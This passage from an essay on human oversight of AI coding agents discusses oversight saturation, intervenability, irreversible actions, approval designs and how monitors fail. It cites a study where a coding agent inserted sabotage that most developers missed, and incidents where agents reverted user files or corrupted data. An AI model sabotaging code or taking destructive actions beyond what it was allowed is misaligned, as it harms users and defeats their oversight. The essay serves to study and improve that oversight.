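Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even at the slowest writing speed and the fastest reading speed, a person would need three and a half hours to read what one agent writes in an hour of continuous work, and more than ten hours to read the output of three. Long and colleagues also cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted.

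*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents work faster than people can review and reviewers start approving by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails, so a team may add a fourth agent because the first three seem to be going well. The problem also occurs outside software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites evidence that oversight gets worse when one operator has to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure.

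### Why stopping is not undoing

A person who does notice a problem needs a useful way to intervene. Herrmann calls this design aim "intervenability". An intervention in this sense temporarily changes what an automated process does, and then the process resumes. Herrmann gives the example of a car parking itself. The driver can pause the car to let a group of small children pass. If it is about to roll over tree roots, she can briefly steer it herself or tell it to turn sooner this one time.

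Intervenability falls between an emergency stop, which would end the parking altogether, and reconfiguring the car, which would change how it parks every time. It requires an interface that shows what the process is doing, suggests possible interventions and makes them easy to start, end and reverse. The user of a coding agent could intervene by blocking one folder for the rest of a task or sending the agent back to an earlier step of its plan. Herrmann also wants interventions to be the exception. If users have to correct a system all the time, its owner should replace or reconfigure it.

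Automatic resumption suits a parking car better than an agent that has misunderstood its task. In some of Yan's incidents, people regained control only briefly, because they had stopped a symptom and the cause was still there when work resumed. An agent should therefore show what it will do next before it continues.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has sent 40 of 100 wrong emails, stopping it prevents only the remaining 60. Undoing its work can cause further harm. In one incident Yan describes, the user typed "STOP" and the agent stopped editing, but then reversed its changes without checking whether the user had unsaved work in the same files. In others, people could not tell which of two saved versions was the real one.

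*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that restoring a system to an earlier state may not undo consequences outside it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work once an agent has taken irreversible actions.

Such actions are rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. Over a long task this still adds up. If each action independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a task of 200 actions would include at least one with a probability of

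1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

In reality irreversible actions probably cluster in certain tasks, so many tasks would contain none and some would contain a lot.

Irreversible actions are rare, so the two styles could be combined. If an agent asked for approval only before irreversible actions, a user would answer about eight requests in every 1,000 actions, few enough to read each one. The user could monitor the other actions and undo any mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether an action can be undone. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A similar delay would help with some irreversible actions. For example, if the agent waited ten minutes before sending an email, the user could still cancel it.

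This combination seems better than either style alone, but it has two weaknesses. Something has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and any it misses will go ahead without a request for approval. An action that is reversible at first can also become irreversible. In another of Yan's incidents, an agent corrupted a file, and the user could have undone the change on the first day if she had known about it. But nobody noticed for days, and by then the backups contained the corrupted version too, so restoring the file brought the damage back.

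### When the agent is faster or knows more

No overseer can follow every step of an agent that writes five times faster than she reads, so her awareness has to be selective. She can know what the agent is trying to achieve, what it is allowed to access or change, which parts of its work have changed, and which of those parts are untested.

An agent's speed matters much less if nothing it does takes effect until a person has reviewed it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes 17 developers who gave their agents fairly small tasks, so that watching live was optional and reviewing the result afterwards was easier. An agent can write code in a separate copy of a program in two minutes and leave it there while a developer takes an hour to review it. If the agent acts directly on bank accounts or machinery, there is no time for that review, and control has to come mainly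 from limits set in advance.

Agents can also ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. But an agent that asks only when its model registers uncertainty will not stop when the model is confident and wrong.

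An agent that knows more than its overseer is harder to oversee. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with planted defects, beginners in the programming language corrected 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Skill at the task itself helped people oversee the agent, so losing that skill matters even for programmers who rarely write code by hand. Less experienced programmers were no less confident, so they had little reason to ask for help.

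Software is often easier to check than to produce because people can run it and see what happens. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes coding unusually easy to supervise, and that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take far more effort. Repeated review also helps little when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge the work, as with a client reading a contract they can't assess.

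An overseer in that position needs evidence that does not come from the agent, such as a test that someone else designed or an independent expert's opinion. If the same agent checks its own work, it may only repeat the original misunderstanding. A separate automated check can do better than a tired person, but the overseer's control then depends on what happens when the check fails or gives no clear result. Anthropic's check returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session. The user then faces the cases that the software could not resolve, perhaps after hours with nothing to decide.
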